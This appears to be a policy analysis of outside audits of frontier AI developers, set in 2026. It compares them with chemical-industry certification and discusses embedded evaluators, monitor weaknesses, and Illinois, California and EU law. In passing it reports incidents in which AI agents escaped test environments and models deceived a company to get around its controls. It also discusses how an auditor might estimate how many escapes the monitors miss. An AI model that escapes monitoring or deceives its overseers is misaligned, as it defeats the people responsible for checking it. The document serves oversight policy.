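Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had turned off a monitor for two days, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log showing the gap. A fair reason for this is that employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the statement was.

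The terms of these reviews have improved partly through bargaining. Reuters reported in mid-October that both developers had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open. Few evaluators are credible enough for their approval to impress a sceptic, so METR may have had more bargaining power than its size suggests.

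### What follows a bad finding

The announced arrangements let evaluators investigate and, within limits, publish their findings. Evaluators can't delay a model's release and, unlike a chemical company's auditor, have no certificate to refuse. A bad finding therefore matters only if the developer or someone else responds to it.

Developers sometimes do act on an outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of a model automating research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This gave Anthropic a good reason to make the changes, because METR would have said publicly if it had not. But METR was correcting an argument in a document, which costs a company much less than postponing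 a product.

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using. The evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published, so the public has only OpenAI's word that it made them. A second visit to check the fixes would have been an easy improvement.

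The summer's incidents give little reason to rely on customers to punish a developer after a bad report, since Anthropic's sales grew strongly despite its own incidents. Governments have reacted more strongly. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and a court may reject it. If the number is roughly correct, METR and Redwood's investigation covered a very small part of the problem.

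According to The Decoder, Amodei had argued in June for stronger measures, namely compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models.

OpenAI says that its November programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but not Altman's promise of employee-like access, which OpenAI did not mention. If he is right, signing the weak accord made it easier for OpenAI to forget Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, so the programme may eventually provide the access Altman promised.

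### A design for stricter audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding system. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would presumably get some of the auditing work, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

An audit under this design would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who examined only the public version of a model might confirm that it refuses to write malicious software but never learn that staff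 run a copy without those safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
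| AAL-2 | Risks across more of the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. They might need to examine a model's internals and training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its decisions, and to interview staff. Each of their conclusions would also depend on certain conditions and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. If an auditor approved a monitor in March and the company replaced the underlying model in April, the approval would expire in April, whereas a chemical company's certificate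 can last for three years.

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

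The current arrangements are far from standardized. METR accepted noticeably different conditions at Anthropic and OpenAI within five weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### One developer, audited twice

The following invented example illustrates the differences between the levels, using the distinctions that Brundage and colleagues draw. A developer called Alder claims that its monitors catch agents that try to leave a test environment.

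For an AAL-1 audit, Alder gives the auditor a model, one test environment, a description of the monitor and a few engineers to talk to. The auditor has the model attempt 200 escapes, and the monitor catches 196. The auditor reports a 98% catch rate for this environment, assuming that Alder uses the same monitor elsewhere and that the tested model is the one it runs.

Alder can now study the four escapes that its monitor missed. But if Alder had installed the monitor in only 20 of its 30 test environments, the audit would miss this even if nobody had lied, because the engineers who met the auditor might never have heard of the other ten.

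A high-level audit would begin with the whole company. The auditor asks Alder to account for all its computing and finds that its 100,000 chips were busy, but the listed projects account for only 93,000. The other 7,000 were running the ten unmonitored environments. The auditor chooses whom to interview, and an engineer says that her team complained in the spring about the missing monitors. Meeting records show that executives read the complaint and put off the repair until after a product launch. The auditor now knows that Alder's claim is false and that its executives had good reason to know it.

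At AAL-2, an auditor might discover much of this from the company's records and staff. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that Alder had faked the records. A dishonest company could list the 7,000 chips under a harmless project so that the totals agreed. To catch this, the auditor would need measurements that Alder could not alter, perhaps from meters built into the hardware. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, presumably because of difficulties like this, and call for research and trials to change that.

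### The developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another, and METR now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models for this reason, though the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

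Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under controlled conditions. The same methods work reasonably well for outside evaluators of AI. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. METR's team at Anthropic is walled off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Evaluators will still remember what they have seen, so it would be sensible to add a waiting period before they could join a rival.

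Security is a better reason to limit publication than to limit evaluators' access. A description of how to get past a monitor would help criminals, so it shouldn't appear in a public report, but the evaluator needs to see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public receives a shorter version.

OpenAI also points out that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. But nobody had set any in September, when Altman made his promise, and Anthropic gave METR broader access without them.

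The hardest disputes are about information that is both a trade secret and important for judging a risk. A person familiar with the negotiations described this to Reuters as a key sticking point. For example, a developer's training method could be both its main commercial advantage and the reason its models have learned to deceive their monitors. An evaluator might need to publish the method to justify a warning, and the developer would have an honest commercial reason to object. A regulator could read the whole report and judge whether the objection was fair, but under a voluntary arrangement the developer can usually decide whether a regulator sees it.

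## Laws that put a government behind AI audits

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require developers to publish safety information but not to have it audited. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In September, California passed two laws that mostly concern the auditors.

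| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Auditors that want the state to recognise their expertise | Anyone who offers or carries out certain AI audits |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay cannot depend on the result | Pay at market rates, not dependent on the result; no reliance on the developer's management | No relationship likely to impair independence; no job talks with the developer during the audit |
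| What is published? | A summary and a redacted audit report | The state's criteria for auditors | Details of each registered auditor |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Loss of state recognition | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| Start | Law from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Law from January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

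### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the act's other requirements on safety and disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered.

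The developer decides what its framework promises, much as a chemical company sets its own targets. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus, while another will wait until a model can help someone with no training. Both build a model that can help the graduate but not the novice. The second developer can pass its audit with no safeguards, while the first breaks the law if its safeguards are a month late.

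The act does make these promises enforceable, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable to a penalty. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, which it did openly in February. The law mainly prevents a developer from leaving a promise on its website while ignoring it. It also gives company lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

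Auditors must look beyond documents and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. They must also explain any important departure from the rules. They are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, without redactions, though the developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on financial interests might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic because of their other business ties, but the act does not define "financial interest". Evaluators can also depend on a developer for computing credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, carries a report that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR spent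 them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Illinois would probably allow such a gift, because a developer may pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

### What Illinois officials can see and do

A developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

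State officials can ask for access to the report, but they get the same redacted copy as everyone else. So the law does little to settle disputes over trade secrets, since the officials who might decide whether a redaction is fair normally can't see what was removed. The legislature does seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps in lawsuits, because it exempted the reports from public records requests.

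The act gives nobody the power to stop a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are tiny for companies of this size. At its July to September sales rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. A developer also cannot legally operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

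Publicity could matter more than the fines. A published finding that a developer had not substantially followed its own safety rules would be useful to customers, insurers and anyone suing over an accident. The act gives private citizens no new right to sue, but they keep their existing rights.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it injured nobody and most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the attack met three conditions, each of which lawyers could dispute: the models deceived the company to get around its controls, they did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

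The act also leaves a gap in its protection for employees. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors among the protected recipients. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn make retaliation a realistic worry. Other laws may protect employees who talk to an auditor, but they would be safer if the act protected them explicitly.

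### California regulates the auditors

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 which auditors count as "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organizations must report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to publish what they find at a developer.

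According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a harder one for systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. The final law omits the commission and both standards. Instead, the agency sets criteria for auditors and convenes working groups to help identify suitable standards.

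AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. From 2029, no one may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering, and the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. In July, the committee noted that California did not yet require any independent AI audits, so the register largely prepares for later laws.

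The legislature also weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions of the bill, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred an auditor from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version forbids only seeking or accepting a job while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI could write a lenient report and apply for a job there a month later. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the independence rules under certain conditions, but if the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state accountancy board must investigate.

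### Should an audit bring legal protection?

An early version of SB 813 offered developers a substantial reward for getting a model certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer with a certified model would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury or property damage. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield".

If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the early version would have required the court to presume that the certified developer had been careful, unless the hospital had strong enough evidence to show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor missed the problem.

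The three laws seem to give an audited developer only this small advantage in a lawsuit. Illinois offers no protection for passing an audit, and its act states that a developer's other legal duties continue.

The chemical evidence suggests that California was right to drop the presumption of care. In Li and Khanna's study, Responsible Care participants had fewer planned inspections, although there was no good evidence that certification had made them safer. The presumption could have done more damage in AI, because lawsuits are one of the main outside pressures on frontier developers in the United States. These developers face few inspectors or binding safety rules, whereas chemical plants still faced both.

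But if the law treats careful and careless developers almost the same, careful ones have less reason to pay for a demanding audit. The state could add a reward later, once there is evidence that developers with good audits have fewer serious incidents. Withdrawing a reward that companies had come to rely on would be much harder than adding one.

### Direct supervision in Europe

The European Union relies more on a public authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

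The fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

The Commission has already sent binding requests for information. A provider that refuses to answer, or gives false information, can be fined for that alone. But sending a request does not mean the Commission has found any wrongdoing, and it is weak evidence of whether the Commission will be willing to order an unsafe model off the market.

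Europe handles two of the weaknesses in Illinois's approach better. The Commission does not have to accept the redactions a developer makes to its audit report, because it can ask for the underlying documents, though it must keep them confidential. The experts who evaluate a model might be the same researchers who would do the work in Illinois, but in Europe they work for the Commission, so a developer cannot replace them for being too strict.

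The European system, however, has no compulsory annual audit. The Commission can evaluate a model if documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer could go for years without an evaluation if nothing attracted the Commission's attention. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to understand what it receives, and it competes for them with the companies it supervises.

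Illinois therefore has a regular check but only weak powers to back it up. The Commission's powers are strong, but it lacks a regular outside check to help it decide where to investigate. The American nuclear operators were subject to both, since their institute visited plants and could turn to a regulator able to shut one down.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's bills

Anthropic endorsed the two California bills in August, and OpenAI announced its support hours before Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that advances in AI capabilities require new AI policy.

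Anthropic's support fits its change of view over two years. The Assembly committee quotes the company as saying in 2024 that it was not yet obvious what kind of compulsory testing would work, and that building a prototype was the way to find out. By June 2026, Amodei was comparing frontier models with aeroplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they can fly. Anthropic's own proposal that month went well beyond SB 813. Under it, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and would be largely free to publish criticism.

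The companies also had self-interested reasons to support the bills. Neither bill requires developers to do anything new, and after the summer's incidents, a favourable report from a state-approved auditor would be more convincing than one from an evaluator the companies had picked themselves. Anthropic told Politico that the industry needed a "lawful, verifiable way" to coordinate the pace of powerful model releases. State-approved auditors could help verify compliance with such an agreement, but SB 813 does not make the agreement lawful because it contains no protection from antitrust law.

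Much of the technology industry disagreed. The committee's analysis lists several trade associations as opponents of the June version and various AI safety groups as supporters. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford an audit and has the most to lose from a careless rival. Smaller firms in a trade association may fear that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory and that they will have to pay for it.

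### Objections to the laws

Business groups argued that California was acting too soon. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. She expected that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. *AB 1405*, an analysis of the bill's 2025 version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a similar concern from the Business Software Alliance, which also said that audits are costly.

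This objection is serious because researchers found no clear benefit from the chemical industry's compulsory audits, and a register could likewise give official standing to a kind of audit that does not work. But the late starting dates partly answer it, and standards might never settle if nobody carries out the audits from which people would learn. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that the two California laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

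Critics who think the laws are too weak have the better case for now. California does not require an audit, and Illinois requires one but lets the developer set the criteria. Illinois also caps the penalty at an amount a large company would barely notice. A developer that considered an honest audit more expensive than the fine could refuse one, although its refusal would be public and the fine would rise to $3 million for later violations.

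The risk of capture, in which companies end up controlling the rules, comes mainly from the standards. SB 813's working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, whose expertise makes them hard to leave out. Illinois requires each framework to describe how the developer takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launch their Standards Authority, its rules could become that consensus, and auditors would be checking the three companies against standards they wrote themselves. A requirement to publish the objections of outside working-group members would make it easier to see whether the companies had got their way.

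### Could Washington override the states?

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for legislation to replace conflicting state laws with a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Illinois and California were still able to legislate.

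Congress could override the state laws, and there are respectable arguments for a single national law. Levi and colleagues describe these laws as an emerging patchwork, and filling in three sets of forms does little to make a developer safer. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the California bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, was less hopeful and called Washington "unable or unwilling" to take the lead. The White House accord that followed three weeks later is voluntary, so it does not displace any state law.

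Illinois has prepared sensibly for a federal law. A developer may comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if officials decide that the federal rules include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires. The accord would presumably not qualify, because it doesn't require anyone to have an audit. Congress could still pass a weaker law that expressly overrides the states, and developers could then escape the annual audit before the first one takes place.

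## Which features of chemical certification could work for AI developers

Certification covers several features that an industry can have or lack separately. Responsible Care, for example, added outside auditors but never required a particular result on pollution. For each of seven features, the table gives the evidence from the chemical industry, the position of AI developers in early December 2026, and the change that would make the feature credible in AI. The last column is inference, since nobody has tried these changes on AI developers.

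| Feature | Chemical evidence | Do AI developers have it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | Compulsory certification had no clear effect on emissions or accidents | Partly: evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, and Illinois requires audits from 2028 | Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Required results | Untested, because the codes set no limits on emissions or accidents | Hardly: developers mostly set their own thresholds | Minimum results that a developer cannot lower by itself |
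| Public performance data | A federal register showed that members were not cutting pollution faster than other firms | No common measure | Shared definitions and compulsory reporting, including near misses |
| Penalties | No expulsions for breaking the code in the first decade, and no benefit for pollution, though accidents probably fell | None known in the Frontier Model Forum, small fines in Illinois, large ones available in Europe | Penalties that outweigh the gain from cutting corners |
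| A regulator in reserve | Responsible Care lacked one; the nuclear operators had one, and a case study judged their scheme highly successful | In Europe since August 2026, but not in the United States | Auditors report serious unrepaired faults to an authority that can stop a release |
| Control of entry | Firms could stay out or leave and still sell chemicals | No: a developer outside the Forum can still release models | A law, or customers, insurers and cloud platforms that refuse developers without a valid audit |
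| Disclosure before and after accidents | Members' accidents did less harm to rivals once the programme began, perhaps because members were more open | Partly: developers disclosed the 2026 incidents, some of them months after the event | Fixed deadlines and independent investigations |

Several of these features work only together. An auditor who finds a serious fault needs someone to report it to, and a penalty achieves little if the developer can avoid it by resigning its membership.

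### Earlier attempts to learn from Responsible Care

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2023 for case studies of safety standards in other industries, as background for possible AI standards. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) links to those he had permission to share, but he had not yet found time to write up his own conclusions. The chemical industry study, Moritz von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, is an undated Google document that reviews other people's research and ends with lessons for AI.

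Von Knebel concludes that AI standards can start out fairly weak, because Responsible Care became stricter over time. But its members had been under the code for about 15 years before outside certification became compulsory. An AI standard that took as long to mature would be of little use for the models that developers are building now. Von Knebel also warns that a weak standard can give a false sense of security.

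He also wants a particularly responsible developer to lead the effort and pass on its norms to the others. Large chemical companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions, and von Knebel thinks this was one of the programme's main achievements. But the leading AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its rivals had made no similar commitment. A developer that sets an example seems to need some protection from competitors that don't follow it.

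Von Knebel's history of the industry's Security Code may be more useful. The chemical association added this code after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. It sorted plants into four tiers by how hard they were to attack, how attractive they were as targets and how bad an attack would be. The riskiest plants had to assess their weaknesses first. The federal government later adopted a similar system of tiers and assessments in its rules on chemical plant security. So a voluntary code can serve as a first draft of a law, as the Forum's testing methods might. However, the government relied heavily on its own inspectors, whereas the industry's code had left verification to outsiders such as insurance auditors and firefighters.

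Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion without studying chemicals. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, they argued that voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough unless a government authority could identify and punish violations. Several contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so this view came partly from inside the industry. Simpson and colleagues were more hopeful about voluntary bodies, but their examples, aviation and nuclear power, both had strong regulators. The pollution studies support Anderljung and colleagues fairly well. The accident study supports them less, because accidents at members' plants seem to have fallen before the association began checking its members.

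### Fewer firms to watch

The Frontier Model Forum's six members form 15 pairs of firms that could monitor each other, compared with 12,720 pairs among the 160 chemical companies in Responsible Care in 1996. AI developers also employ people who know where a rival would be tempted to save money, and each leading developer has a large stake in the industry's reputation. Von Knebel concludes that AI standards should concentrate on the few most influential developers, while Responsible Care depended on winning over a large majority of firms.

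Having only a few firms makes monitoring easier only if someone can inspect them. Google's engineers could recognize a careless test environment, but they can't inspect OpenAI's. An evaluator that works at several developers could compare their test environments without telling any of them how the others build their models.

Having so few firms also makes it harder to learn whether an audit works. If they all adopt it in the same year, researchers will have no firms without it for comparison. Each company could instead introduce a new practice gradually. Suppose six developers have 20 test environments each. They could draw lots to choose 60 of the 120 for a new kind of inspection, then compare how often agents escape from the inspected environments and from the rest. This would work for practices that can differ between teams, but not for decisions that a board makes for the whole company.

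Even a small industry may have too many independent decision-makers. Trout applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI. When several well-meaning people can each take a risky action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one releases such a model is about 10% with five developers and about 33% with 20. Penalties do little to prevent this because the developers making these mistakes believe their models are safe. Requiring developers to show their safety case to someone else before a release would help more.

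### No common measure of safety

The federal emissions register was so useful because a pound of a given solvent is the same substance at every plant. AI developers have no comparable unit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds more disagreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the outcome of a clinical trial or the standard for a safe aircraft.

A raw count of escaped agents, the obvious candidate after the summer's incidents, could be badly misleading. Suppose developer A reports 3 escapes in a year and developer B reports 30. B looks ten times worse. But if A's agents worked for 1 million hours and B's for 20 million, A reported 3 escapes per million hours and B reported 1.5. If A's monitors also detect only one escape in ten, while B's detect nine in ten, the true rates are about 30 per million hours for A and 1.7 for B, which makes A's rate about 18 times higher.

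A useful public measure would therefore need to include the number of incidents, the amount of activity, and an independent estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss. An auditor could make that estimate by staging escapes without warning the staff. The tests would have to vary, because a developer could train its models or tune its monitors to pass a fixed test.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is more optimistic about certification. It points out that developers already produce much of the evidence a certifier would need, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. It proposes several tiers of certificate. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible organisations already generate, and higher ones would require progressively stronger evidence of results. Requiring evidence of results would go further than the chemical audits did.

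The lowest tier could repeat an old problem, though. If a careless developer can earn a certificate with documents it already has, outsiders can't use the certificate to identify careful firms. According to the proposal itself, certification may also fail to change behaviour if buyers don't care enough, and labels in other industries depend on market and policy conditions to be effective. Anthropic's growing sales suggest that developers' customers may not make certification effective.

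Data collection should start before the audits do. The emissions register had only three years of figures from before Responsible Care, so researchers were unsure how fast members had already been improving. Illinois's reporting duties start a year before its audits, but the state defines a serious incident so narrowly that developers may file few reports. Records of smaller failures from 2027 would give researchers a much better baseline.

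### Audits that go out of date

A chemical company's certificate can last three years. A developer that released a major model every three months would release 12 in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls an audit before release a "moving target" for this reason.

An approval can also become obsolete when the model has not changed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, or by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model cannot break into a well-defended network. If the developer lets the same model run for a week instead of an hour in May, with a set of hacking tools, the March finding becomes very weak evidence about the risk.

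Ansari suggests drug regulation as a better guide than one-time approval. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale to learn what it does in actual use. Similarly, an evaluator with continuing access could reassess an AI model whenever its developer adds tools, gives it more computing time or replaces a monitor. This would require more staff than the small teams now working at the developers.

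Rapid change is also the best argument for copying the part of the chemical audits that examines a company's procedures for finding and correcting mistakes. Such procedures should stay useful longer than a measurement of one model. For example, a rule that teams must report suspicious behaviour to a single person who can stop an experiment should help with next year's model too. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an audit of procedures is not enough by itself, but it could usefully accompany tests of each new system.

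The standard also needs regular revision. Von Knebel quotes advice that Responsible Care needs a fresh evaluation every five to seven years to avoid becoming "stale", and an admission that the association let this happen in the late 1990s. Five years would cover many generations of AI models, so an AI standard probably needs a review every few months.

### Accidents too severe to learn from

Chemical companies organised themselves after Bhopal, and American nuclear operators did so after Three Mile Island. Trout notes that from 1975 a federal law made nuclear operators share the cost of any accident too large for the ordinary insurance, which gave each a direct financial interest in the others' safety. But they would pay only after an accident, and this shared interest was not enough to make them create an effective safety body or an insurer of their own until Three Mile Island had happened.

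AI developers can't safely wait to learn from a disaster like Bhopal. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the harm would far outweigh anything people learned about AI safety. Penalties also lose much of their effect for disasters this large, because a bankrupt company can't pay them.

A milder accident may be enough to prompt reform. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. The AI industry already has a safety body in the Forum, although Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute.

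Learning from near misses requires people to report them. Ansari takes two rules from aviation. Incident reporting should be separate from legal liability, and the companies that operate the technology should be separate from both the regulator and the accident investigators. OpenAI's arrangement after July only partly met the second rule, because the company chose its own investigators. An independent investigation board could have decided for itself how far back to look.

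### How large a penalty has to be

An invented example shows why careful self-interest is not enough. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by leaving some of its test environments unmonitored, but this raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the developer $2 billion and would cost its rivals $6 billion through lost trust and stricter rules.

The developer's expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. It saves $50 million, so its expected gain is $30 million. For the industry as a whole, the expected loss is 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million, which is more than the $50 million saved. The developer's rivals would want to stop it, but it has no financial reason to change its decision.

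A penalty can close the $30 million gap if

chance of detection × size of penalty = $30 million

A penalty of $100 million is enough if the developer has a 30% chance of being caught. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to be $600 million. At these values the developer would expect to break even, so in practice the penalty would have to be a little larger.

By this rough test, Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would not deter this developer even if the state were certain to catch it. The maximum European fine for a company with annual sales of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. That would deter the developer with a 2% chance of detection, provided that the shortcut broke European rules and the Commission imposed the full amount.

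A voluntary association is in a weaker position, because the most it can take from a member is the value of membership. If membership were worth $40 million to the developer, the threat of expulsion would deter it from cutting corners only if the association had at least a 75% chance of catching it. Membership would be worth much more if insurers or large customers insisted on it. Von Knebel reports that some insurance brokers offered chemical companies discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability premiums, depending on how fully the companies had adopted Responsible Care.

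The example also leaves out the public. Suppose the accident would do another $20 billion of damage that neither the developer nor its rivals would have to pay for. The expected cost to everyone would then be 1% of $28 billion, or $280 million, but the expected cost to the industry would still be only $80 million. An industry body that cared only about its members' money would permit a shortcut that saved $100 million. Even a well-run industry body could therefore set its penalties too low.

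Real managers do not know these probabilities, and many failures do not come from a calculation. OpenAI's missed warnings look more like the result of poor communication between teams than of a decision to save money. A penalty might still have helped by giving senior managers a reason to ask what their teams had seen.

### Why rare penalties are hard to interpret

Responsible Care had not expelled any member for breaking its code by the time researchers first studied it. As von Knebel notes, this could mean that enforcement was weak or that every member was complying. The number of penalties therefore cannot show how well a programme is enforced.

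Suppose ten developers face the choice described above every year, and the penalty for cutting corners is $150 million. They cut corners whenever the expected penalty is below $30 million.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the developers do | Penalties in an average decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.5 million | All cut corners | 1 |
| 10% | $15 million | All cut corners | 10 |
| 19% | $28.5 million | All cut corners | 19 |
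| 30% | $45 million | None cut corners | 0 |

An outsider could hardly tell the worst enforcement system from the best by counting penalties. Penalties are most frequent when inspectors are fairly good but the expected penalty is still slightly too small to deter violations. A sudden increase in penalties could therefore mean that enforcement is improving rather than that developers are becoming more careless.

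A lack of penalties could reflect either compliance or a failure to detect violations, depending on how likely inspectors were to catch them. In the first years of Responsible Care, when firms graded themselves, that chance was close to zero, so the lack of expulsions is poor evidence of compliance. The nuclear institute had reported an operator to the regulator only twice, but it inspected plants regularly, so its small number of reports is much more likely to reflect good behaviour. The threat was also real. Trout describes a case in which information from the institute led to the removal of an operator's chief executive and chief operating officer.

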